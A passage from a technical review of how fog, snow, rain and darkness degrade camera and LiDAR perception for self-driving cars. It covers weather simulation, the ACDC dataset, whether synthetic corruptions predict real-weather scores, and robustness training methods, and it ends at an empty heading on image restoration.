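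Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, offer a replacement that uses the same formula as Foggy Cityscapes. For photographs without depth data, they estimate the distances with a neural network. They set the severity levels on indoor pictures so that each corruption with a counterpart in ImageNet-C reduces structural similarity by the same average amount as that counterpart. These levels could be too severe outdoors, because fog that halves the contrast of a wall 5 metres away has a visibility of about 22 metres, which would hide most of a street. If benchmarks use the indoor settings for outdoor photographs, that may be one reason why all 61 detectors in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* failed on depth-based fog.

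### LiDAR pulses cross the fog twice

A camera receives light that has crossed the fog once, but a laser pulse has to travel to the object and back. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, start from a standard model of the sensor in which the peak power of the echo from an object at range R is

P = C × ρ × exp(−2αR) / R²

Here C is a constant of the scanner, ρ is the reflectivity of the object, and α is the attenuation coefficient, written as β in the camera model. With α = 0.02 and an object 50 metres away, the scanner receives only exp(−2), or about 14%, of the pulse energy that would return in clear air. The camera still receives 37% of the object's light at this distance.

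According to the formula, a scanner that can just detect a certain surface at 100 metres in clear air can detect it only to about 43 metres in this fog.

The fog also produces its own echoes. Each droplet returns very little light, but droplets lie along the whole beam, and the nearest ones return the most. Because the laser and the receiver sit side by side, the receiver detects no light from the first stretch of the beam, so the fog's echo peaks a short distance in front of the scanner. Many scanners report only the strongest echo of each pulse. If the object's echo is weaker than the fog's, such a scanner reports a point in mid-air and misses the object.

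In one real recording that Hahner and colleagues show, a hill rises on the left of the road and open land lies on the right. False points appear only on the right, because the hill returns a stronger echo than the fog. Their scanner can also report the last echo of each pulse. These last echoes contain less noise but still many false points.

For each point in a clear-weather recording, the simulation multiplies the intensity by exp(−2αR) and calculates the strongest echo the fog would return along the same beam. If the fog's echo is stronger than the point's reduced intensity, the simulation moves the point towards the scanner, with some random variation so that the false points do not form a perfect circle. Otherwise the point stays where it is, with its reduced intensity. The published algorithm never deletes a point, although a real scanner records nothing when all the echoes are too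 weak.

Hahner and colleagues tested the simulation on Seeing Through Fog, a dataset of real drives in bad weather. They trained five detectors on clear recordings, with and without simulated fog. The table gives the AP for cars of two of them, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Detector and training data | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN, clear only | 77.1 | 70.2 | 46.0 |
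| PV-RCNN, with simulated fog | 76.8 | 71.0 | 47.4 |
| PointPillars, clear only | 74.6 | 68.5 | 35.2 |
| PointPillars, with simulated fog | 74.6 | 69.0 | 39.1 |

All five detectors detected cars in dense fog better after training with simulated fog, and they lost little or no accuracy in clear weather. But the gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to fog. PV-RCNN's car AP is 31 points lower in dense fog than in clear weather, and training with simulated fog recovers 1.4 of those points. Its pedestrian AP in dense fog fell slightly after this training, from 41.9 to 40.7.

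Either the simulation lacks something important or the echoes of many cars are missing from the data. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the loss. Hahner and colleagues also tried keeping only the points where the strongest and last echoes agree, which removes much of the fog noise. This filter raised PV-RCNN's score in dense fog by only 0.2 points, as one would expect if missing points do more harm than false ones.

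### Snowflakes and wet roads

Snow needs a different model because flakes are large and far apart, so one LiDAR beam may hit several flakes and the next none. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) simulates individual flakes as opaque spheres scattered around the scanner, with their number and size depending on the snowfall rate. For every beam, the program calculates which flakes are in the way and what fraction of the beam each one blocks.

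The simulated beam is 3 centimetres wide at 10 metres and 15 centimetres at 50 metres, so a 5-millimetre flake blocks a sixth of its width at 10 metres but only a thirtieth at 50 metres. Nearby flakes also return much stronger echoes, so most of the false points should lie close to the car. The simulation places each point where the strongest echo came from, as the fog simulation does.

Snowfall often leaves the road wet, and a film of water reflects much of the laser light away from the scanner. The program calculates this loss for films between 0.1 and 1.2 millimetres thick and deletes road points whose echo falls below the scanner's noise level. In Seeing Through Fog, wet roads are the main cause of missing road points.

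The test used 3,916 snowy frames from the same dataset. Hahner and colleagues counted a frame as heavy snowfall if a 10 by 2 by 2 metre box in front of the car contained at least 80 points that a snow filter would remove. PV-RCNN's AP for cars was 45.4 in clear weather, 41.1 in light snowfall and 39.7 in heavy snowfall. These scores are not comparable with those for fog because the evaluation differs. Training with simulated snow and wet ground raised the score in heavy snowfall to 41.8, which recovered over a third of the loss. The other six detectors gained between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

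Two alternatives did worse. Training with simulated fog lowered PV-RCNN's score in heavy snowfall to 38.2, so not all simulated weather helps a detector. Removing the flakes with the snow filter gave 38.6, because the filter also deletes points from real objects.

### Rain, and why radar copes with fog

A large raindrop falls at about 9 metres per second, so during an exposure of a hundredth of a second it appears as a streak 9 centimetres long. The drop bends light from a wide part of the scene towards the camera, so the streak's brightness depends on the surroundings. Distant drops are too small to show up individually and together act like thin fog.

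*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) renders rain in photographs by combining a simulator for the falling drops with an estimate of the scene's lighting. Participants in a user study judged the result 40% more realistic than earlier rain rendering. On rainy versions of KITTI and Cityscapes, object detectors lost about 15% of their accuracy and segmentation networks lost about 60%. Some of the difference may arise because a detector can often recognise a car from its visible parts, while a segmentation network has to label every pixel.

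A renderer that adds only rain streaks leaves out the wet road and its reflections, such as the upside-down image of a tail light below the real one. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) extends the work of Halder and colleagues by combining the physical model with image translation, in which a neural network learns the overall look of rainy photographs. The paper's main reason for simulating rain is that measuring the effect of rain at 100 millimetres per hour would otherwise require a labelled dataset recorded entirely in such rain, and cloudbursts are rare and short. Drops on the lens are a separate problem and need their own data.

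Fog hardly weakens radar because radar waves are far longer than fog droplets. A typical droplet is about a hundredth of a millimetre across, which is roughly ten times the wavelength of a LiDAR's infrared light but only a four-hundredth of the wavelength of a 77-gigahertz radar. When particles are much smaller than the wavelength, the share of the incoming wave that they scatter is proportional to the fourth power of the ratio of size to wavelength, so for radar in fog it is far less than a millionth. The water also absorbs a little of the wave, but this loss is small over the distances that matter to a car. Heavy rain weakens radar more than fog does because raindrops are a few millimetres across, close to the radar's wavelength.

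### Checking simulations in a fog chamber

Researchers can check such models in a fog chamber, a closed hall filled with artificial fog of known density. Because they also know the distance to each target, they can compare the measured echo with the one the formula predicts. A chamber also allows a fair comparison of sensors. The LIBRE project, for example, exposed several LiDAR models to rain and fog in a weather chamber.

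The size of a fog chamber limits how well it can reproduce fog on a road. Bijelic and colleagues, who published Seeing Through Fog in 2020, based their LiDAR fog simulation on measurements in a chamber 30 metres long. To reproduce the signal loss at 100 metres, the fog in such a chamber has to be more than three times as dense, and denser fog sends stronger false echoes back to the scanner. Every beam in a chamber also eventually hits a wall, whereas many beams on a road meet only fog.

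This may explain why the physical model of Hahner and colleagues reproduced the half circle of false points that appears on the open side of a real road, while the chamber-based simulation did not. All five detectors also scored 0.4 to 1.1 points higher on cars in real dense fog after training with the physical model. A chamber is therefore good for measuring individual quantities such as attenuation, but a simulation also has to match recordings from real roads.

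### Generated weather

Physical models handle fog well, but snow on roofs, spray behind tyres and moving wipers are hard to describe with equations. The latest programs learn these effects from real videos. Most use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, and guide them with a clear-weather recording so that its labels still apply to the generated images.

There is a trade-off between generating realistic weather and keeping the labels valid. In *AutoAWG*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of guidance for the generative model. When they gave it only a depth map, an image classifier recognised the intended weather in every frame, but a detector's mAP on the generated frames was only 52. Detailed line drawings raised the mAP to 65, but the intended weather was recognisable in only 56% of frames. The final version uses line drawings for vehicles,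 people and signs and looser guidance elsewhere. With this version, the intended weather was recognisable in 95% of frames and the mAP was 66.

Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, trained their model on 7,000 real videos of bad weather. No camera can record the same moment in sunshine and in snow, so they used other networks to create an artificial clear version of each video and taught their model to turn it back into the real one. A vision-language model, which can assess images and answer questions about them, then rated the realism of the generated weather:

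| Program | Realism score |
|---|---|
| RealWeather | 4.99 |
| AutoAWG | 4.82 |
| IntrinsicWeather | 4.68 |
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | 4.16 |
| WeatherEdit | 3.63 |
| Wan2.1-VACE | 2.24 |

The labels fit the translated images less well than one would expect from looking at them. Ning and colleagues compared the outlines of lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians before and after translation. The overlap (IoU) was 0.54, and it rose to 0.69 after extra training that rewarded the model for preserving the outlines.

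A high realism score also does not guarantee that generated weather is as difficult for a detector as real weather. Hu and colleagues come closest to testing this by running a 3D detector on real nuScenes scenes and regenerated versions of them. On the rainy scenes, mAP fell from 34.4 on the real frames to 29.3 on the generated ones. The real frames already contained rain, so the generator seems to have caused this loss. An engineer testing with generated rain would therefore blame the weather for some detection errors that the generator caused.

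Night is the weak point of these programs. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, turned Cityscapes images into four conditions with their program Gen4Seg and compared them with real photographs from ACDC. They did the same for GenVal, another diffusion-based program, for Multi-weather, which uses an older type of generative network, for the driving simulator SHIFT and for Foggy Cityscapes. The Fréchet inception distance measures how far the statistics of two sets of images differ, so lower is better:

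| | Snow | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen4Seg | 151 | 143 | 137 | 187 |
| GenVal | 165 | 172 | 155 | 182 |
| Multi-weather | 197 | 190 | – | 154 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | – | – | 164 | – |
| SHIFT | – | 242 | 273 | 274 |

Gen4Seg's images are closest to the real photographs in snow, rain and fog, but at night the older Multi-weather is closer than both diffusion-based programs. The distances also include differences between the cities in the two datasets, so even perfectly simulated fog would not have a distance of zero. It is also unclear which photographs served as the reference. The paper names ACDC's images of normal conditions, but it reports a distance of zero for ACDC's bad-weather images, which makes sense only if those were the reference.

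Yin and colleagues suspect that diffusion models have difficulty changing brightness and light. Simulating night is also harder than simulating fog. A program can calculate fog from a clear image and a depth map, but a daytime photograph does not show which lamps and headlights would be on at night or what they would light up. RealWeather can also produce night scenes, but Ning and colleagues did not train it to do so and show only examples, without scores.

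## The ACDC dataset and whether artificial corruptions predict real weather

The real photographs that Yin and colleagues compared with generated weather come from ACDC (Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) introduced after creating Foggy Cityscapes. *ACDC* presents 4,006 labelled images of driving in fog, rain and snow and at night, each paired with a photograph of the same place on a clear day. The dataset uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so researchers can measure how a network trained on Cityscapes performs in real bad weather. They can also check whether the same networks withstand both artificial corruptions and real weather.

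### Every route driven twice

Sakaridis and colleagues drove around Switzerland for several days, mostly in towns, with a GoPro camera on the car. Each bad-weather recording has only one adverse condition, so the foggy drives, for instance, took place by day and without rain or snow. The team kept only the stretches where the condition was pronounced. In the snowy recordings, this could mean falling snow or just snow on the ground.

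They then drove every route again on a clear day and used GPS positions to find the matching frames. Matching each frame to the nearest position can fail where a route loops back on itself, because the car passes the same point twice. They therefore matched the two drives as a whole, using an algorithm that minimizes the total distance between paired frames.

ACDC has about 1,000 labelled images per condition, taken at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. Half of them form the test set. Training and test images come from different areas, so a network cannot do well by memorising a street.

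ACDC has no rainy nights, which are probably harder than rain or darkness alone. The camera also sat behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and on clear days. Some of the difference between a rainy image and its clear counterpart may therefore come from the windscreen.

### Pixels that nobody can identify

An annotator labelling a photograph of a snow-covered street may not be able to see where the road ends and the pavement begins. Leaving such areas unlabelled would remove the hardest pixels from the test and inflate every network's score. Guessing would put errors into the reference labels, which is why Sakaridis and colleagues consider the bad-weather labels in BDD100K unreliable.

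The clear view solves most of the problem. Annotators first labelled only the pixels in the bad-weather image that they were sure about. They then used the clear view and the video frames surrounding the image to fill in gaps and correct mistakes, leaving blank whatever was still unclear. This took 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours in total.

A mask marks a pixel as "invalid" if its label changed between the two stages, meaning that a person could not reliably identify the pixel from the bad-weather image alone. The ordinary mIoU does not use this mask, so a network loses points for missing things that a person would also have missed, and no network can be expected to match its clear-weather score.

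Sakaridis and colleagues also offer a score that takes the mask into account. The network has to output a confidence for every pixel, and a pixel with a confidence below some threshold counts as one that the network has declared invalid. The score for a class is then

(TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

TI (true invalid) is the number of pixels that both the network and the mask label invalid, and FI (false invalid) is the number that the network labels invalid although a person could identify them. The final score is an average over many thresholds.

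After training on ACDC's night images, DeepLabv3+ scores 59.2 at night with confidence set to the maximum at every pixel. Its own confidence values give 59.1 at night and lower the score by 2 to 3 points in the other three conditions, so they are evidently a poor guide to which pixels are uncertain. Given the mask of uncertain pixels, the network would score 67.1 at night, a gain of 8 points. The gain would be 4 points in fog and less than 2 in rain and snow, so darkness seems to hide more from people than the other conditions do.

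### Cityscapes networks on ACDC

Sakaridis and colleagues tested five networks that other researchers had trained on Cityscapes. The last row of the table shows one of them, HRNet, after training on ACDC instead. All figures are mIoU.

| Network | Clean Cityscapes | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | – | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | – | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
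| DeepLabv2 | 65.1 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| DANet | – | 34.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 33.3 |
| HRNet | 80.4 | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| HRNet, trained on ACDC | – | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

Night is the hardest condition for all five networks and rain the easiest. HRNet keeps only a quarter of its clean score at night. It scores 15 points higher than DeepLabv2 on clean Cityscapes images but slightly lower on ACDC as a whole (35.3 against 38.0). Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that HRNet has overfitted to Cityscapes. When they trained it on both datasets together, it scored 74.8 on ACDC and 81.2 on Cityscapes, so it lost no accuracy in clear weather.

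Training on ACDC recovers about three quarters of the performance HRNet loses at night. The night images evidently still contain most of the information the network needs, but a network trained only on clear daytime images cannot use it. Labelled images are expensive, though, and methods that adapt a network without them recovered much less.

In the BDD100K experiment by Yu and colleagues, training on images from other hours recovered only about a third of the loss. The tasks differ, but ACDC's training images also come from the same camera and country as its test images, unlike the Cityscapes images. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that location cannot explain the loss because both datasets come from central Europe, which leaves the camera as a possible explanation.

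An experiment in the ACDC paper suggests that weather is not the only factor. On night images, DeepLabv3+ scored 40.7 when trained only on the foggy images and 46.0 when trained only on the rainy ones, compared with 25.0 when trained on Cityscapes. The fog and rain images were recorded in daytime, so the network cannot have learned about darkness from them. It may have learned to cope with low contrast, or it may have adapted to Swiss streets filmed with a GoPro. Scores on the matching clear-weather images would distinguish between these explanations, but the 2021 dataset has labels only for the bad-weather images.

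Judging which condition is worst also requires the scores for individual classes. At night, the five Cityscapes networks score between 0.1 and 6.6 on sky, compared with 80 or more in rain. Cityscapes has no night images, so these networks were never trained on a black sky. This error hardly matters for driving, but losing 95 points on one of 19 classes lowers the mIoU by 5 points.

All five networks segment people worse in fog than at night. RefineNet's score for "person" is 27.4 in fog and 40.8 at night, and DeepLabv2's is 17.6 in fog and 44.1 at night. Sakaridis and colleagues found the same weakness in networks trained on each condition. They attribute it to distant people, who cover few pixels and lose their contrast in fog. For pedestrians, night may not be the condition that needs the most work, although mIoU alone suggests it is.

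### Other recordings of real bad weather

Before ACDC, pixel labels for real bad weather were scarce. Sakaridis and colleagues went through the 10,000 BDD100K images with such labels by hand and found 1,346 that showed fog, night, rain or snow, of which only 23 showed fog. The best night labels were in Dark Zurich, which has 201 images and already used a clear view to help annotators. Datasets with boxes are larger and often include other sensors:

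| Dataset | Size | Sensors | Difficult conditions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 4,006 images | camera | fog, night, rain, snow | pixel classes, mask of uncertain pixels |
| BDD100K | 100,000 videos | camera | night, rain, snow, a little fog | boxes on one frame per video, pixel classes on 10,000 images |
| Dark Zurich | 201 labelled images | camera | night | pixel classes, mask of uncertain pixels |
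| DAWN | 1,027 images | camera | fog, rain, snow, sand | boxes |
| Seeing Through Fog | 12,000 samples from roads, 1,500 from a fog chamber | cameras, LiDAR, radar | fog, rain, snow | boxes for 100,000 objects |
| CADC | 7,000 frames | eight cameras, LiDAR | snow | 3D boxes |
| Boreas | 350 km of driving | camera, LiDAR, radar | night, rain, snow | vehicle position, some 3D boxes |
| K-Radar | 35,000 frames | 4D radar, LiDAR, cameras | fog, night, rain, snow | 3D boxes |
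| MUSES | 2,500 scenes | camera, event camera, LiDAR, radar | fog, rain and snow, by day and at night | pixel classes, individual objects |
| WeatherProof | about 174,000 images | camera | fog, rain, snow | pixel classes |

The datasets suit different purposes. The samples in Seeing Through Fog come from over 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe, according to Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets*. CADC was recorded on winter roads in Canada, and Boreas on a single Toronto route driven repeatedly for a year, which makes it good for studying how the same place changes with the seasons. K-Radar has a 4D radar, which also measures elevation, and is mainly useful for combining sensors. MUSES includes bad weather at night, which ACDC lacks, and has an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole images. WeatherProof, like ACDC, pairs bad-weather images with clear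 ones. DAWN is small and, as Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) note in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, has no official training and test split, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

The same weather label can mean different things in different datasets. Michaelis and colleagues note that "rainy" images in BDD100K often show only a wet road. This is because each label describes a single frame from a video, in which falling rain is hard to see but wet asphalt is obvious. BDD100K also has no tag for a street still wet after rain, so "rainy" is the closest choice. Reflections on a wet road make detection harder, but they do not blur the image or hide distant objects as heavy rain does. For ACDC, the team chose stretches where the rain was intense.

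### Whether the corruptions predict the scores

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri and colleagues at the University of Mannheim used ACDC to test whether artificial corruptions predict real ones. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and scored each one on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions. They used only severity 3, because they consider severity 1 too weak and 5 too strong. The 26 combinations of architecture and backbone range from UNet, a design from 2015, to recent transformers.

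They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if plotting one score against the other puts the networks exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if the scores have no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for.

| Artificial corruption | ACDC images | Correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
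| Mean of all 15 | all | 0.76 | 58% |
| Snow | snow | 0.87 | 75% |
| Frost | fog | 0.68 | 46% |
| Fog | fog | 0.35 | 12% |
| Brightness | night | 0.27 | 7% |

The lowest score over the 15 corruptions predicted the ACDC score slightly better than the mean score did. The table has no row for rain because none of the corruptions simulates it.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions can reliably replace real conditions when comparing networks, and that researchers need not record bad weather. The first claim is partly right, but a correlation of 0.76 leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, so an engineer comparing networks with similar scores may well choose the wrong one.

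The second half does not follow, because a correlation does not measure the size of the loss. Suppose three networks score 70, 60 and 50 under corruption. The correlation is exactly 1 whether they score 40, 30 and 20 in real weather or 7, 6 and 5. A manufacturer deciding whether a car may drive in fog needs to know which case applies, and can find out only from recordings made in fog.

Even the correlation between the two tests across networks may have little to do with weather. A network that segments everything better will tend to score higher on both tests, and with designs from 2015 to 2023 in the comparison, this alone could produce a high correlation. The study does not control for accuracy on clean images, which it could have done by correlating the share of the clean score that each network keeps on each test. Clean accuracy probably does not explain all of the correlation, since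 HRNet beats DeepLabv2 on clean images and scores lower on ACDC. But newer networks also tend to have transformer backbones and more pretraining, which may help with both corruptions and weather.

Agnihotri and colleagues take the 0.87 correlation between scores on artificial and real snow as a sign that the corruption imitates the effects of real snow well, though they concede that the two look different to a person. The corruption adds falling flakes, whereas many of the ACDC images mainly show snow on the ground, which makes the road look like the pavement. There is no obvious reason why falling flakes would have the same effect. Frost, an overlay of ice crystals, also predicts the scores in real fog much better than artificial fog does. It seems more likely that snow and frost are difficult corruptions that separate robust networks from fragile ones. A full table of correlations between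 all 15 corruptions and all four conditions would settle this. If artificial snow predicted scores in real fog and at night as well as it predicts scores in real snow, its resemblance to real snow would be irrelevant.

The correlation for fog may be weak because the standard fog corruption ignores distance, or because it is fairly mild and the networks differ too little on it for any correlation to show. With 26 networks, a correlation of 0.35 is also imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.65. An obvious next step would be to repeat the test with Foggy Cityscapes, where the fog depends on distance. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to add corruptions that take depth into account.

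Comparing brightness with night is close to meaningless, because the brightness corruption makes images brighter, and a network that performs well on overexposed daylight images will not necessarily perform well in darkness. The 0.27 therefore shows that the standard set has no suitable corruption for night, the condition in which networks lose the most performance, but not that artificial corruptions cannot predict performance at night.

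### Why one detector loses nothing in rain and another a third

Michaelis and colleagues also tested their detector on real weather. They trained Faster R-CNN on BDD100K images tagged "clear" and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy weather. They kept the three sets the same size because average precision (AP) tends to fall as a test set grows. AP was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. They did not test it in fog because the validation images include only 13 foggy ones. In a separate experiment, they trained on daytime images, and AP fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night.

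Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, report far greater losses. They trained five detectors on 12,424 BDD100K images from clear days and tested them on ACDC without adaptation (a source-only test). The score is mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, over cars, buses, trucks and people. The table below gives the share of the clean score that some of these models kept, with HRNet's segmentation results for comparison. The row for cars and people averages only those two classes.

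| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (Michaelis and colleagues) | BDD100K | BDD100K | – | 99% | 85% | 72% |
| YOLO11m | BDD100K | ACDC | 101% | 76% | 76% | 46% |
| YOLO11m, cars and people | BDD100K | ACDC | 95% | 86% | 96% | 73% |
| DETR | BDD100K | ACDC | 97% | 65% | 76% | 37% |
| HRNet (segmentation) | Cityscapes | ACDC | 48% | 56% | 44% | 26% |

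DETR, a transformer-based detector, had the largest loss that Mahin and colleagues report, 62.9% at night. The other four detectors lost between 50% and 58% at night. DETR was already weak in clear weather, with an mAP of 28 against 68 for YOLO11m. It is known to learn slowly, and 100 passes through a fairly small training set were probably too few.

Much of this loss comes from buses and trucks. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, yet each class makes up a quarter of the score. YOLO11m's AP at night fell by 22% for cars and 35% for people, but by 78% for buses and 91% for trucks. For cars and people alone, the loss is 27%, about half the published figure and nearly the same as Michaelis and colleagues found on BDD100K. The match is partly luck, because they used a stricter score and different classes. Still, for the common classes, a loss of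 between a quarter and a third at night is a better estimate than the published figure.

The results for buses also show that something besides the weather changed. In snow by day, YOLO11m detected cars as well as it did on clear American roads, but its AP for buses dropped by 58%. A bus is larger than a car and should be easier to see through snow. The AP most likely dropped because Swiss buses look different from the American ones in the training data, although chance may also play a part, since the snowy images contain only 68 buses. The country and the camera changed along with the weather, although Mahin and colleagues write that their design isolates the effect of the environment.

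ACDC images also contain fewer cars, between 4 and 5 each, compared with about 11 in the clear BDD100K test images. Cars therefore overlap less, and probably fewer of them are small and distant, which makes ACDC easier and hides some of the loss caused by weather. This may explain why three of the five detectors lost no accuracy in real fog, while the same kind of detector lost half its accuracy in simulated fog with 150 metres of visibility.

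The labels may also contribute to this contradiction. Foggy Cityscapes still has labels for cars that the fog hides. In ACDC, a clear view of the same scene helps annotators label buildings and kerbs, but it doesn't help with cars, because different cars were on the road that day. If a car was invisible in the fog, it probably has no label, and the detector isn't penalised for missing it. A segmentation network is still penalised for missing walls, fences and pavements hidden by the fog, which may be one reason why HRNet did so badly in the same conditions.

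The rain scores are the least trustworthy. On BDD100K, the "rainy" images are often just wet, and the split by weather does not account for the time of day. If the clear images include more night scenes than the rainy ones, the difference in lighting would hide part of the effect of rain. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy images from ACDC, but ACDC has only 1,000 labelled rainy images, and they do not explain where the others come from. So neither the 1% loss nor the 24% loss is a good estimate of how steady, heavy rain affects a detector.

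Night is the worst condition in all of these comparisons, but average precision does not show how many objects a car would miss. Taylor and colleagues measured this directly for YOLOv8x, a larger relative of the detectors above. They chose a confidence threshold at which the detector missed at most 20% of the objects in BDD100K's clear daytime images. At the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, depending on the weather, which is more than a car could brake for.

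## Stylised training images and other ways to train a more robust model

Labelling one ACDC image took over three hours, and no dataset covers every condition a car will meet, so engineers have tried to make networks more robust without real images of the target conditions. They can alter clear-weather training images, add simulated weather to them, restore the camera image before detection, or start from a backbone pretrained on a huge image collection.

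### Repainting photographs

Michaelis and colleagues repainted their training images in the style of random paintings, a method called stylisation. A pretrained network turns the photograph and the painting into features. The program then shifts and rescales the photograph's features x so that, in each channel, their mean μ and standard deviation σ match those of the painting:

new x = σ(painting) × (x − μ(photo)) / σ(photo) + μ(painting)

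A decoder network turns the result back into an image. A car may now have a brushstroke texture, but it keeps its outline and position, so its bounding box is still correct. If textures are random during training, the detector has to rely less on texture, which noise and snow easily destroy, and more on shape.

The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN after training on the original Cityscapes images, on stylised versions only, and on both together:

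| Training images | Clean | Mean over 15 corruptions | Simulated fog, 150 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.4 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 22.5 |
| Combined | 36.3 | 17.2 | 26.2 |

The detector trained only on stylised images keeps the largest share of its clean score under corruption, 52% against 47% for the combined training. But its clean score is 8 points lower because it never trained on ordinary photographs. On COCO, it also did worse under corruption than the standard detector (14.1 against 18.2). The combined set shows every object once with its real texture and once with a false one, so the detector can still learn from texture but also needs shape to find the stylised objects.

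The gains were much smaller in real conditions. On BDD100K, combined training recovered only 1 of the 8.5 points that the standard detector lost at night. It gained 0.6 points in snow. One reason may be that Cityscapes has so few training images that any added variety helps. Combined training raised the corrupted score by 41% on Cityscapes but by only 12% on COCO, which has about 40 times as many images.

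Michaelis and colleagues also tested detectors trained on unaltered images but with backbones pretrained on stylised ones. This pretraining raised the score on corrupted COCO images by at most 0.7 points, compared with 2.2 for combined training.

### Painting-by-Numbers

Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020) pointed out a problem with this explanation in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*. Their stylised Cityscapes images were noisy, so a network trained on them may become more robust simply because it has trained on noise.

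Their own method, Painting-by-Numbers, removes texture without adding noise. It takes the segmentation labels of a training image and fills each class with a random flat colour, so that all the road might be purple and all the cars green. It then blends this map with the photograph:

blended image = α × coloured map + (1 − α) × photograph

Suppose α is 0.7, the road's random colour has a brightness of 200, and two neighbouring road pixels have brightnesses of 100 and 110. After blending, their brightnesses are 170 and 173. The difference due to the asphalt's texture has shrunk from 10 to 3, while the edge of the road usually stands out more because the pavement has a different random colour.

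Kamann and colleagues blended coloured maps into half of the images in each training batch. They drew the map's weight, α, at random from a range with a lower limit of 0.5 or 0.7 and an upper limit of 0.99. Using the coloured maps alone (α = 1) for that half did not make the network more robust, apparently because it learned to handle maps and photographs separately. Filling each class with its average real colour did not help either, because the network could learn those colours. The method lengthens training by 2.5% and adds no computing time in the car.

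These are the mIoU scores of DeepLabv3+ with the Xception-71 backbone on Cityscapes:

| | Standard training | Painting-by-Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.9 | 78.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.0 | 35.5 |
| Impulse noise | 11.5 | 38.4 |
| Altered saturation | 45.7 | 69.1 |
| Brightness | 67.0 | 74.9 |
| Fog | 63.9 | 65.4 |
| Snow | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| Defocus blur | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| JPEG compression | 36.1 | 22.2 |

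After this training, noise and colour changes do far less damage, snow does about as much as before, and blur and JPEG compression do more. All five backbones in the study lost accuracy under defocus blur and JPEG compression. Kamann and colleagues explain that blur smears the outlines the network now relies on, and that compression adds false outlines.

The noise scores probably overstate robustness somewhat, because Kamann and colleagues chose the range of α by testing on Gaussian noise. The Tübingen benchmark's rules forbid this kind of tuning.

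To check whether the network had learned shapes, the Painting-by-Numbers paper replaced all the pixels of one class with that class's average colour. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the standard network then recognised 25% of car pixels, and the one trained with Painting-by-Numbers recognised 79%. For buildings, the standard network did better, with 89% against 51%, presumably because buildings have no typical outline. Shape therefore seems to matter, but it may not explain every gain. A network trained on images with purple roads also learns that colour is unreliable, which could by itself account for the improvement under altered saturation.

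### Training on simulated fog

Engineers who know which conditions to expect can add them to the training images. This hardly helps with other conditions, and Kamann and colleagues warn that it can lower accuracy on clean images.

Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, compared this approach with dehazing, which removes fog from the image before detection. They recorded 666 scenes in the driving simulator CARLA and added fog at three densities, using the same formula as Foggy Cityscapes. They measured the YOLOv8-m detector's mAP for vehicles only, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. It scored 69.2 without fog.

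| Detector | 165 m visibility | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| Trained on clear images, fog removed before detection | 62.7 | 55.7 | 43.8 |
| Trained on foggy images | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

In the densest fog, dehazing recovers 40% of the performance lost to fog, and training on fog recovers 89%. Panwar and colleagues rightly argue that a dehazer cannot restore what the fog has erased, but this can't be the main reason for the difference, because the fog-trained detector found most of the vehicles in the same foggy images. More likely, the clear-weather detector did worse because it had not been trained on the artefacts that dehazing leaves. Training a detector on dehazed images would have tested this.

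The test was easy for the fog-trained detectors, though, because Panwar and colleagues trained a separate one for each fog density and tested it on fog from the same program. A car would need either a way to select the right detector for the current visibility or a single detector that handles all densities. The comparison also gives no scores for the fog-trained detectors on clear images, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown. Half of the scenes are also at night, when the formula's assumption of even daylight does not hold.

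Training on simulated fog has helped much less in real fog, both for the segmentation network of Sakaridis and colleagues and for the LiDAR detectors of Hahner and colleagues.

### Restoring the image before detection

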